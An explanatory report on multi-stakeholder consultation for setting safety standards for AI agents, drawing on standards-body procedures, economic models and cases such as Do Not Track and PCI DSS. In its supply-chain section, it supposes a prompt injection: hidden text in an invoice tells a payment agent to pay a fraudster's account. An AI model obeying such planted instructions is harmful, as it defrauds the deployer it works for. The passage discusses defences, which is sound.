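# Multi-stakeholder consultation in setting safety standards for agentic AI systems

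## AI agents, the parties behind them, and how a standard is agreed

An AI agent, or agentic AI system, is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting with limited supervision. Building and running an agent usually involves several organisations, so no single one can write a complete set of safety rules for it. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have therefore tried various ways of developing safety standards together. A safety standard is a shared, written specification of what a party must do, measure or show to keep a system safe. Consultation is any organised way of taking views from outside the body that writes the standard. It is "multi-stakeholder" when the views come from several kinds of party, such as companies at different points in the supply chain, regulators and independent researchers.

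### What counts as an agent

Most definitions of AI agents agree on the core features. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of the European Union's AI Act, describes agents as systems that act independently towards complex goals with only limited human oversight. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a machine-learning model with memory and "scaffolding", the ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and passes its output on. The agent acts by sending commands to tools, which are separate software services. Unlike a chatbot, which interacts only with its user, an agent also interacts with the outside world, for example by placing an order on a website.

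Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed a firmer threshold to decide which products to survey. They required a system to do most of a task alone, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, have write access to a computer, and handle vague requests and new tasks. They also excluded products that serve only one domain, so an agent that only processes invoices would fall outside their survey, even though it could send a company's money to the wrong account.

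Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish autonomy over goals from autonomy over means. The human user sets the goal, and the system works out how to reach it and revises its approach as new information arrives. A company that buys an agent therefore cannot list in advance everything the agent will do, which makes it hard to write rules for agents.

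### One invoice and the parties that touch it

A manufacturer that receives a few hundred supplier invoices a week might buy an agent that reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order, emails the supplier about any discrepancy and schedules the payment.

The *model developer* trained the language model inside the agent. For each step, the agent's software sends text to the model and gets text back. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) lists what the company hosting the model can see of this exchange, which is the input, the output, the time, the session and the account. The host does not see the tools, the surrounding software or what happens in the world afterwards. A developer that hosts its own model can therefore read the invoice in its logs but cannot tell whether the payment went out. If another firm hosts the model, the developer may not see even the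 logs. The developer can retrain the model and, if it hosts the model itself, close the account.

The *system integrator* connected the model to the manufacturer's software. It wrote the standing instructions, chose the tools and decided when the agent must stop and ask a person. That gives it more control over the agent's conduct than anyone else, but it did not train the model. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, the integrator depends on the developer for information about the model's limits, and the developer cannot foresee every risk created by a particular set of tools.

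The *cloud provider* supplies the computers and platform services. It can observe logins, traffic and computing load, and it can restrict or cut off access, but it has little reason to know what a correct invoice looks like. The role sometimes overlaps with others. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who holds influence in AI supply chains, large infrastructure companies often also supply intermediate services, such as monitoring and deployment.

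One *tool provider* runs the accounting package, and another, the bank, runs the payment interface. Each sees a properly authorised request but none of the reasoning behind it. Each can set limits on its tool and can also change it without asking. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security research, warns that models, plug-ins and protective filters may come from separate suppliers with independent update cycles. The agent's behaviour can then shift even when neither the integrator nor the manufacturer has changed it.

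The manufacturer is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the agent into use and is responsible for its operation. It sets spending limits, decides who reviews what, and sees the effect on its accounts. The *user* is the clerk who gives the agent its work, reads its summaries and approves the payments the agent refers. The supplier, whom Reed and colleagues would call the *recipient*, sees only an email or a missing payment.

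A fraudster might send an invoice with hidden text instructing the agent to pay a new bank account. The developer could train the model to ignore instructions inside documents, the integrator could require a human check whenever bank details change, the bank could delay first payments to an unknown payee, and the manufacturer could cap what the agent may pay on its own. Each might reasonably assume that one of the others has dealt with the risk. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk escapes notice in such a chain: firms keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; a firm may not realise that it has created a risk; or the risk may come from the combination of parts and appear only in use. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) makes the general point that each actor can usually see and control only the components it manages.

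This is the practical case for consultation, and Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI were already calling in 2023 for agreed baseline responsibilities for each party. However, the parties have unequal bargaining power. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. An integrator that has built around one model's quirks may find it costly to switch, and a mid-sized manufacturer has even less bargaining power.

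### "Provider" and "deployer" in European law

The terms for these roles vary. In the technology industry, a "provider" is often whoever sells access to a model or a cloud, and "deployer" can mean the firm that builds a model into a product. The AI Act uses "provider" for the company behind either a model or a finished AI system, and "deployer" for the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Reed and colleagues call the Act's wording unhelpful and reserve "deployer" for the firm that builds a model into a product.

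| Role | In the invoice example | Term in the AI Act | Term in Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Developer |
| System integrator | Builds the invoice agent | Provider of an AI system | Deployer |
| Deployer | The manufacturer | Deployer | User |

Each term carries legal duties, and a firm can move from one role to another. The Act places its heaviest demands on "high-risk" systems, including those used to decide access to education. If a college used the invoice agent to sort applications for places, the college would become the provider of a high-risk system. Under a 2026 amendment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, the original provider would then have to hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. Those duties would not apply if the original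 provider had clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system to a high-risk use.

### Kinds of standard

According to HL7 UK, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognised body". Documents that fit this definition serve quite different purposes.

Interoperability standards let separate products work together. They include agent protocols, which specify how agents connect to tools, data, payment systems or one another. Chan and colleagues observe that a communication protocol is useful only if both sides adopt it, whereas a mechanism for undoing an agent's mistakes helps a firm even if no other firm adopts it. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to agree on protocols, but may not have one to agree on safety measures.

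A management standard concerns the organisation. ISO/IEC (2021) define a management system as the connected elements an organisation uses to set policies, objectives and the processes for reaching those objectives. Such a standard might require the manufacturer to have someone review the agent's errors and keep records, which an auditor could confirm without running the agent.

A test or performance standard specifies how to measure the agent itself, or what result it must reach. This kind of standard comes closest to what most people mean by safety, and it is the hardest to write. Gardhouse and colleagues note that accuracy presupposes a clear standard of correctness, which many agent tasks lack. For example, judging whether an agent should have queried an unusual invoice is harder than checking whether it paid the right sum to the right account.

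Standards also differ in their force. A *voluntary* standard binds a firm only if the firm chooses it, or a customer or a law requires it. A *harmonised* standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested, and those who follow it are presumed to comply with EU law. Those who comply in another way have to prove it. A *de facto* standard is one that most of the market uses, whether or not a committee has approved it. ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, tell committees in the first part of their Directives to cancel or convert a project that will finish so late that the market adopts something else (ISO/IEC, 2026).

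### Why researchers and regulators take part

The firms in the supply chain know the most about agents, but they also bear the cost of strict rules. Gardhouse and colleagues fear that too much industry involvement in writing standards could weaken the constraints on agents. Academics and other independent researchers contribute methods of measurement and check what firms report about themselves. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information to fill 240 safety-related entries across the 30 agents they studied, and found none for 135 of the entries. Only four agents came with agent-specific safety evaluations. The researchers counted published material and ran no tests of their own, so some firms may have done safety work they never released, but a standards committee cannot use unreleased work. Independence is also a matter of degree. Microsoft, which sells both cloud services and agents,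 funded the research by Reed and colleagues.

Regulators have the authority to attach legal consequences to a standard, demand documents that a competitor or a professor could only request, and act against a firm that ignores the standard. They also know which rules they could enforce in practice.

### Forms of consultation

The forms below run roughly from the least influence to the most.

In a *request for information*, an agency asks open questions, often before it has drafted anything. Anyone may answer, and the agency alone decides what to do with the answers. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published such a request in January 2026 on behalf of its AI testing centre, then called CAISI and now CAISSI. NIST asked for practices and methods for measuring and improving the security of agent systems.

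*Comment on a draft* lets outsiders respond to a specific text. At ISO and the IEC, the national standards bodies normally have eight weeks to comment on a committee draft, and the committee must respond to every comment but need not accept any. In a *listening session*, participants speak directly to the officials or drafters, who can ask questions and hear the parties disagree with one another, but the host still makes the decision. Whether a session gives participants more influence than a written comment depends on the host, since a comment that must be answered in writing can count for more than ten minutes of speaking.

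A *seat in a drafting group* lets a participant propose wording for the standard. National bodies and partner organisations appoint the experts in ISO and IEC working groups, which work by consensus. Experts from national bodies act in a personal capacity, even when a company with an interest in the standard pays their salary. The group recommends a text to its parent committee, which makes the decision.

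A *vote in a committee* gives its holder a share in the decision itself. In the joint committees of ISO and the IEC, each country's national body casts one vote, so a cloud company has to persuade that body. A draft passes the main ballot if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's active members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. Suppose 20 active members vote 14 to 6 in favour. The draft meets the first condition, with 70 per cent in favour, but fails the second, with 30 per cent against. If ten countries that are not active members also vote in favour, only 6 of the 30 votes are against, and the draft passes.

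An engineer who wrote a clause two years before the final ballot may have shaped the standard more than any voter, because at that ballot a country can vote only yes or no and the committee can make no more technical changes. ISO and the IEC give a project 36 months to reach the final stage, with one possible extension of up to 12 months, and cancel it if it misses the deadline.

### What consensus means

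Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the IEC's official vocabulary, gives the definition both organisations use: "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important section of the interests concerned. The process must also try to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not imply unanimity.

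ISO/IEC leave it to the committee's leadership to decide, case by case, which interests count as important. If cloud providers alone kept objecting to a rule on logging what agents do, the chair would have to decide whether they were an important part of the interests concerned. If so, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but it need not succeed, and the Directives state that sustained opposition is not a veto. The objectors may appeal. If doubt remains about a revised draft, a two-thirds vote can decide whether it goes to the main ballot.

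### The World Trade Organization's six principles

Countries can use standards to keep out foreign goods, so the World Trade Organization (WTO) takes an interest in how standards are developed. In 2000, its committee on technical barriers to trade adopted six principles for international standards. The WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017) contains their full text.

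*Transparency* requires a standards body to announce a project early, circulate the draft while it can still be changed, and allow time for written comments, so that affected parties learn of the rules before they are final. *Openness* requires the body to offer membership without discrimination to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, and to include them at every stage from the first proposal to the vote. Otherwise, a small group could set the agenda and let everyone else only comment.

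*Impartiality and consensus* is meant to prevent capture, in which a shared process is bent towards the interests of the firms it should bind. The process may not favour a particular supplier, country or region, even in the fees charged for documents. *Effectiveness and relevance* is meant to prevent standards that are out of date or distort competition. Under this principle, performance requirements are preferable to design requirements, so a standard for invoice agents should limit wrong payments rather than prescribe one company's software.

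Under the *coherence* principle, standards bodies should not duplicate one another's work, since an integrator might otherwise face two standards that it cannot meet at once. The *development dimension* calls for tangible help, such as technical assistance, because the cost of taking part may keep poorer countries out of a committee that is formally open to every country.

These principles are meant for fair trade and do not set how much protection a standard must give. A committee could follow all six and still publish a standard too weak to stop the fraudulent invoice. They remain the usual test of procedure, and trade ministers again cited the decision as good practice in the WTO's *Strengthening Regulatory Cooperation to Reduce Technical Barriers to Trade* (2024). Weiss (2016), writing for the American standards body ASTM, concludes from the decision that a standard is international because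 of the process behind it, not the name of the body that issued it. By that reasoning, an industry consortium can qualify if it lets the other parties take part.

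## Before AI: what older standards committees showed about agreement and delay

A committee can follow all six WTO principles and still take years to agree, or never agree. Economists have studied why since at least the 1980s, mainly for interoperability standards, which they usually call compatibility standards. In their models, agreement depends on what each participant would gain if its preferred standard were chosen and what it would lose if there were no standard.

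### Two firms and one missing standard

Suppose two accounting-software firms each have their own file format for electronic invoices. Customers would buy more from both firms if they shared one format, but each firm wants that format to be its own. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, describe the payoffs as follows. Each firm earns B if both keep their own formats. If they settle on one, the firm that gives up its format earns C, and the firm whose format wins earns C plus D. D might come from patents, a head start or products already built. If C is larger than B, even the firm that gives up its format is better off than it would be with two formats.

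Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets*, compared three ways to resolve this situation. In a simplified version of their game, with invented numbers, B is 10, C is 24 and D is 8, so the winner earns 32. Each month without a decision costs each firm 3, and both firms follow the same strategy.

In the *committee*, the firms meet once a month, and each either insists on its format or gives way. If exactly one gives way, they have a standard. Otherwise they meet again the next month. Economists call this a war of attrition. Each firm gives way with probability one quarter, because at that rate the other gains nothing by changing its behaviour. A firm that insists gets 32 a quarter of the time and otherwise faces another month, which is worth 20, so it averages 23. A firm that gives way gets 24 three-quarters of the time and 20 otherwise, which also averages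 23.

Under *market leadership*, the firms do not talk. Each month, each firm either launches its format for good or waits. If one launches, the other follows. If both launch in the same month, customers are stuck with two formats. The same reasoning gives a launch probability of one half. At that probability, launching brings 10 or 32 and waiting brings 24 or 18, with an equal chance of each, so both average 21.

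In the *hybrid*, the firms meet each month, and if both insist, either may launch before the next meeting.

| Route | Average delay | Chance of ending with two formats | Average payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 1.7 months | None | 23 |
| Market leadership | 0.3 months | 33 per cent | 21 |
| Hybrid | 0.3 months | 20 per cent | 23.5 |

Immediate agreement would be worth 28 on average, so delay alone loses 5 per firm. The committee is certain to agree only because the firms in this example never walk out. If they conceded at the same rate but gave up after six failed meetings, they would end with no standard about 6 per cent of the time.

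The ranking in the table matches Farrell and Saloner's result. They found that a committee is slower than the market but more likely to reach a common standard, and that it does better overall even after counting the value of speed. A hybrid, in which firms on the committee can also act alone, did better still. The more agreement mattered relative to the conflict between firms, the more the hybrid resembled a pure committee.

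These results rest on the strong assumptions that the firms know the payoffs, cannot pay each other off or merge their designs, and would both rather lose than have no standard. Delaney and Driouchi (2024), in *A Game-Theoretic Real Options Approach to the Adoption of Industry Compatibility Standards*, relaxed some of these by letting the payoffs change unpredictably over time and letting the firms differ in when they would want to adopt. In their model, a firm negotiates until it expects to earn more by leading than by following, then launches alone. They conclude that neither route is better in general, since at any given moment only one of them makes sense for a firm. This is useful to a firm choosing its next move but less useful to a government deciding whether to convene a committee, because a firm's best move may still leave its customers with two formats.

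Van Wegberg (2003), in *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions*, is more cautious about the hybrid. A firm that sells its own design while sitting on the committee may be trying to pressure the committee, and the industry can still end up with incompatible products. Van Wegberg suggests that the best protection is for the committee to agree before its members commit themselves. According to Farrell and Simcoe, starting early has a drawback because companies have little reason to contribute technology before they see a market for it, so early standards depend heavily on universities and government laboratories.

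Committees can also shorten the wait by standardising only the parts on which members agree, or by putting rivals in separate groups, though both options sacrifice some compatibility. Another option is to let a neutral party break deadlocks. In a model by Farrell and Simcoe (2009), this may improve on both endless bargaining and an immediate random choice, even if the neutral party knows nothing about which proposal is better.

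For safety standards, the most important assumption is that C is larger than B. Two firms with incompatible invoice formats both lose sales, but a firm facing a costly safety rule may be content with no rule, and then it has no reason to give way.

### How commercial stakes slowed the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards the internet runs on, and its engineers now work on protocols for AI agents too. It began in 1986 as a small community of academic and government researchers. In the 1990s its decisions started to affect large markets. For example, one group working on instant messaging received proposals from Microsoft and AOL while they were competing for that market.

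The IETF does this work in public, which allowed Simcoe (2010) to measure the effect on speed. The study, *Standard Setting Committees*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2012, covers 2,601 drafts submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. Drafts that became standards took an average of 774 days from first submission to final revision.

Simcoe measured commercial interest in each working group by the share of organisations on its mailing list with a .com or .net address, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Simply comparing this ratio with delay would be misleading, because commercially important technology may also be more complicated. He therefore used the groups' informational and experimental papers as a control. These go through the same review as standards but do not carry the IETF's endorsement, so companies have much less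 reason to fight over them. If complexity or slow reviewers caused the delay, standards and these papers should have slowed down together.

As the commercial share rose, standards took longer, while the control documents took about the same time as before. Simcoe estimated that each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to a standard, relative to the controls. The share rose by about 30 points over the period, adding nearly eight months of deliberation per standard. Alternative analyses gave between 4.2 and 12.3 days per point, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The effect was largest near the top of the internet's technical layers, where companies were building new applications.

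This extra delay was about five months longer for standards with an academic or non-profit author. Simcoe attributes this to such authors having less to trade. A large company can win support by offering a patent licence or by backing a rival's proposal in another committee. A university researcher who works on one or two standards has little to offer except arguments for the proposal. This makes it harder to include independent researchers in a drafting group, since they may need longer than others to get a proposal through and often have the least money to keep participating.

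The extra months may have led to better standards. In Simcoe's model, a committee in conflict also holds out for a better design, and an earlier analysis of the same data found that slower standards later attracted more citations. The citations could mean that the slower standards were better, or only that people argue longer about important things. The study covers only technical standards, which users benefit from adopting.

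### Rough consensus

The IETF has no formal membership, as the legal guide *Governance, Process, And Getting Things Done* explains, so it has no list of people entitled to vote. Working groups decide by "rough consensus" instead, because a company could win a vote by sending more employees. The older IETF guidelines that Simcoe describes treat rough consensus as the dominant view in the group, with support from well over 51 per cent of active participants.

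Pete Resnick, an experienced IETF participant, gave a different account in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014). This guidance explains the reasoning behind the IETF's formal rules in unusual detail but does not change them. Resnick argues that a chair should judge consensus by the objections, not by the number of people on each side. A group has rough consensus when it has addressed every technical objection, even if it has not accepted them all.

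Suppose twenty engineers support a design and one says that it will fail on slow connections. If nobody has examined that claim, the group does not have rough consensus, despite the twenty-to-one majority. The chair has to ask whether the objector is right. The group might change the design, or it might test it and decide that poor performance on slow connections is acceptable because the design has some other benefit. In the second case, the chair can declare rough consensus even though the objector still disagrees.

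Resnick describes how a group could have rough consensus with five people in favour and a hundred against. The hundred might be newcomers who all repeat an objection that the group has already answered, which adds no new information.

IETF meetings sometimes ask participants to hum for or against a proposal. The hum gives the chair a rough sense of opinion without a count, and Resnick says it should start a discussion rather than settle one. He also warns against trading support, where one faction accepts another's weak proposal in exchange for support of its own. Economists see such trades as a way to avoid delay, but Resnick worries that they leave a technical problem in the standard.

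The method gives a lot of power to the chair, who decides whether the group has really answered an objection. The IETF limits that power by giving the group a last chance to comment after the chair declares consensus. A steering group of about twenty experienced participants then reviews the document and invites comments from the whole IETF. Anyone who thinks the chair got it wrong can also appeal.

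Unlike an ISO or IEC committee, an IETF group cannot resort to a two-thirds vote when its members disagree. This makes it harder for a large company to get its way by sending many people, but disputes can also drag on more easily. The IETF's approach works best when participants share a goal and can test their disagreements. They can test whether a design fails on slow connections, for example, but not how much privacy people should have.

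### Do Not Track

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, faced that kind of question when it set up a Tracking Protection Working Group in 2011. Advertising companies recorded which sites people visited and used the records to choose advertisements. The US Federal Trade Commission had suggested in 2010 that people should have a simple way to refuse. Browser makers then began to add a Do Not Track setting, which sent a short signal with every request for a web page.

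Sending the signal was technically easy, but a website that received it could respond however it liked. The working group planned two documents, one to define the signal and one to set out what a company that received it had to do. Advertisers, browser makers, privacy advocates and academics took part, and they expected to finish in 2012.

They disagreed about almost everything in the second document, starting with what "tracking" meant. The advertising industry already had an opt-out scheme that stopped companies from using a person's browsing history to choose advertisements but let them keep collecting much of the data. Privacy advocates wanted the signal to stop most of the collection, because they saw little value in a setting that only hid its results.

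The group argued just as much about the exceptions. Advertisers said they needed some data to bill customers, detect fraud and limit how often one person saw the same advertisement, and wanted to keep using it for market research. Advocates accepted some of these purposes but objected to the unique identifiers that companies attached to each browser, since anyone holding the identifiers could rebuild a browsing history. The group also disagreed about how thoroughly a company had to strip data of identifying details before the rules stopped applying.

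Companies also disagreed with one another. The drafts placed lighter duties on the site a person had chosen to visit than on outside companies whose advertisements appeared there. Independent advertising networks feared that this would favour large firms with popular sites of their own, because those firms could keep collecting data about their visitors.

In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser, Internet Explorer 10, would turn on the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers had been willing to honour the signal when a small share of users chose it deliberately, but not when it might cover most users of a major browser. The Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry's main self-regulatory group, told its members that they could ignore the signal from that browser. Roy Fielding, an editor of the W3C specification, wrote a change to the widely used Apache web server software that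 made it do the same, because he thought the signal no longer expressed the user's own decision.

W3C groups also work by consensus, and when this one could not agree, its chairs asked for written objections to each option and chose the one with the weakest objections. In July 2013 they used this method to reject the advertising industry's proposed text as the basis for further work. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and one of the group's best-known privacy advocates, resigned later that month because he saw no prospect of agreement. The Digital Advertising Alliance left in September.

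The remaining members finished drafts of both documents, which reached the stage where the W3C invites companies to try out a specification. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had put its work into practice, and neither document became an official standard.

In the terms of Farrell and Simcoe's model, B was larger than C for the advertisers, who could go on tracking people for as long as there was no standard. The two software firms in the earlier example would be in the same position if each earned 26 without a common format and only 24 after losing the argument. Neither would ever give way, and more meetings would not help. A longer discussion or a more skilful chair could have cleared up misunderstandings, but could not have changed the advertisers' payoffs.

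Broad membership brought the disputes into the open, and the group could hardly have written workable rules without the companies that held the data. The decision rule was reasonable, since it kept the best-represented industry from winning just by outnumbering the others. But the chairs could decide only what the document said. The companies that lost could leave without penalty, and the document had little effect without them.

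Companies faced no consequence for refusing. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that promised to honour the signal and then broke its promise, but no federal law required companies to make the promise. A California law of 2013 obliged websites to say how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by saying that it ignored it. If Congress had been about to impose a stricter rule, the advertisers might have preferred an agreed standard. Such a rule seemed a real possibility in 2011 but had become less likely by 2013.

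### The payment card standard

In the early 2000s, each card network had its own security programme for shops that accepted its cards, so a shop might have to satisfy several sets of rules. In 2004, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB combined their programmes into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). In 2006, they founded a council to maintain it.

The standard has twelve main requirements, such as protecting stored card data, restricting access to it and testing security regularly. It applies to any organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. The networks could impose it without a law because a shop cannot take cards without a contract with a bank, and the bank cannot offer that service without a contract with the networks. If the shop does not comply, the networks can fine the bank, and the bank's contract lets it pass the fine on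 to the shop. As a last resort, the shop can lose the ability to take cards.

The checks vary with the merchant's size. Visa, for instance, requires a yearly assessment of merchants with more than six million Visa transactions a year, usually by an outside assessor the council has approved. Most small shops fill in a self-assessment questionnaire instead.

Shops, banks and technology suppliers can comment on drafts, and some sit on an advisory board. The council counted more than 6,000 comments from over 200 organisations on version 4.0, published in 2022. But the founding networks keep control of the council, and a retailer that dislikes the final text cannot vote to block it. The networks can decide much more easily than the Do Not Track group could because they are few and have similar interests. Every network benefits when criminals steal fewer card numbers.

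Even with contracts behind it, full compliance has been patchy. Verizon, which sells security assessments and so has an interest in the subject, reported for years on the organisations it examined. In 2012, 11.1 per cent of them met every requirement when assessors checked between their annual certifications. The share rose to 55.4 per cent in 2016, fell to 27.9 per cent in 2019 and recovered to 43.4 per cent in 2020. These figures suggest that many organisations prepared for the annual assessment and let their compliance lapse afterwards. They do not show that most ignored the standard, because missing one control out of hundreds counts as a failure. Verizon's customers are also not a random sample, and the figures may not apply to the many small shops that assess themselves.

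It is harder to establish whether the standard prevents theft. Heartland Payment Systems, a company that processed card payments, passed its assessment in 2008. In January 2009 it disclosed that criminals had broken into its network, and prosecutors later put the number of stolen card numbers at about 130 million. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies after the disclosure. A Visa executive said that year that investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant when it was breached. But investigators who examine a company's systems after a theft will nearly always find some requirement that it missed, so almost no breach could count against the standard.

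Retailers have objected to the way the card networks' security standard divides the burden. The National Retail Federation, their American trade association, told a congressional subcommittee in 2009 that shops would rather not keep card numbers at all, but had to keep them to deal with disputed payments under the card companies' own rules. On this view, the networks had created part of the risk and then charged merchants for managing it. Deleting the data might have done more good than adding security to the database, but the networks, which wrote the standard, would have had to change their own practices.

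The penalties have also drawn complaints. The shoe and clothing retailer Genesco sued Visa in 2013 over about $13 million that Visa had collected through Genesco's banks after a breach. Genesco denied that it had broken the rules, but the banks had already paid Visa and recovered the money from Genesco. Unlike FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers, the card council has no public regulator to hear such complaints or reject a bad rule.

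For safety standards, the card networks' power over access matters more than their technical expertise. They could enforce a standard because merchants needed access that only the networks could provide. A cloud provider or leading model developer may have similar power over firms that build AI agents, since it can withdraw a service they depend on. It could require safety measures through its contracts without waiting for every party to agree. It would also be tempted to put most of the duties on its customers, and a comment period alone would give those customers little power to refuse.

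## 2018 to 2024: AI principles, the NIST risk framework and voluntary commitments

The first bodies to write rules for AI had far less power over AI companies than the card networks had over shops. The European Commission asked an expert group for ethics guidelines, the US standards agency NIST wrote a risk framework for voluntary use, and governments later negotiated promises directly with AI companies. Most of this work came before AI agents were widely on sale, but governments and companies have since used the same consultation methods for agents.

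### The European expert group

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and a separate set of policy and investment recommendations. The Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* had provided for up to 30 members. According to AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy organisation that won a seat, about 500 applied, and the Commission appointed 52.

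In slides, Metzinger (2019), a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted trade associations with the companies and arrived at 26, half the group. They counted only four experts in ethics. Breton (2022), then the responsible commissioner, put the final membership at 50 in answer to a question from the European Parliament. The last ten seats included four for public authorities, he explained, so the civil society share was smaller than it looked. He defended the number of companies by saying that the Commission needed firms of different sizes and sectors.

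The group's rules gave the smaller camps some protection. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes them in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Members adopted documents by consensus, so no sector could outvote another, and anyone who disagreed could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion. They had nine months and met nine times. AlgorithmWatch's *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* reports criticism of the haste and of the 14 working groups that met in parallel.

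The group published a draft on 18 December 2018 and received more than 500 comments before the consultation closed on 1 February 2019. It changed the text where commenters broadly agreed. Many had complained that the draft blurred ethics and law, so the final version treats "lawful" and "ethical" as separate conditions. Others asked what to do when two principles conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs. It also widened the guidelines from AI made in Europe to all AI used there. Commenters disagreed about other issues, such as the long-term risks of very capable AI, and their comments on these only repeated the disagreement among the group's members.

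### The dispute over red lines

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should rule out. According to Klöver and Fanta, their list included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide what they are. A leaked early draft still had a "Red Lines" heading, according to the law firm Freshfields. By December the heading had become "critical concerns", and the AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) acknowledged that members had not agreed how serious they were.

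Metzinger blamed the industry members, who had pressed to remove the words "red lines" and "non-negotiable". Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave a similar account and named the head of the trade association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. Metzinger's wider charge was "ethics washing", defined in the slides as cultivating ethical debate in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation.

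The charge fits some parts of the record better than others. According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics in the group, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, rather than companies, opposed the passage on long-term risks, such as conscious machines or AI that improves itself beyond human control. The academics threatened to leave if it stayed, and it was reduced to a footnote. Smuha adds that opinion on the most disputed points often did not divide by sector. The final guidelines also kept a general prohibition, under which work should not go ahead in a given form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. But this left companies to decide for themselves whether such a trade-off existed, which a named list of forbidden uses would have prevented.

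The consensus process produced guidelines with 52 signatories, including Metzinger, their best-known critic. No member wrote a dissent. In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud" and also the best text of its kind in the world. Someone who read only the guidelines could not have known how deeply the members disagreed.

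### From guidelines to the AI Act

The guidelines set seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination, societal and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. A list of questions showed how to apply them. The group had wanted to try the list on real cases before publishing it but ran out of time, so more than 350 organisations tested it afterwards, and a revised version appeared in July 2020.

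By then the Commission was preparing a law. The group's second document, from June 2019, had asked for binding rules graded by risk, with a precautionary approach to unacceptable harms. Smuha and Yeung say in *The European Union's AI Act* that nobody can know whether that advice persuaded the Commission's incoming president, who promised legislation a few weeks later. The group's influence on the text is easier to trace, because the Commission stated in the memorandum to its 2021 proposal that the duties for high-risk systems derived from the guidelines. Those duties cover data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security.

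The other requirements fared worse. Smuha and Yeung, who was also a member of the group, criticise the Commission for treating AI as a product to certify, like a toy or a measuring instrument, and for largely neglecting the group's concern with democracy and the rule of law. The Commission's proposal gave no rights to people affected by AI systems. *Recital 27* of the European Union's final Act lists all seven requirements, but as non-binding principles that should inform voluntary codes and standards.

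In 2024, elected legislators wrote into law much of the list of red lines that industry members had kept out of the voluntary guidelines in 2019. The Act bans social scoring and, with exceptions, the police use of live facial recognition in public places. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. It omits autonomous weapons because it does not cover military uses. The Act counts against the strongest version of Metzinger's charge, since the ethical debate did not replace regulation. The debate may still have delayed regulation. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time.

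### How NIST wrote its framework

The US Congress instead gave the job to an agency. In the defence authorisation act for 2021, it told NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, according to the law firm commentary *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST staff controlled the drafting throughout. Outsiders had several chances to comment but no vote, and no group of members had to sign the result.

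| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2021 | Request for information, with replies due on 19 August and later on 15 September |
| October 2021 | First workshop |
| 14 December 2021 | Concept paper, with comments due on 25 January 2022 |
| 17 March 2022 | Initial draft, with comments due on 29 April and a second workshop on 29 to 31 March |
| 18 August 2022 | Second draft, together with a draft "Playbook" of suggested actions |
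| October 2022 | Third workshop |
| 26 January 2023 | Version 1.0 |

The whole sequence took 18 months. Desmond's *NIST Rolls Out AI Risk Management Framework* reports about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the process as "consensus-driven", though this consensus was looser than that of ISO or the IETF. NIST undertook to consider every suggestion, but a company that objected to a passage had no procedure for delaying it.

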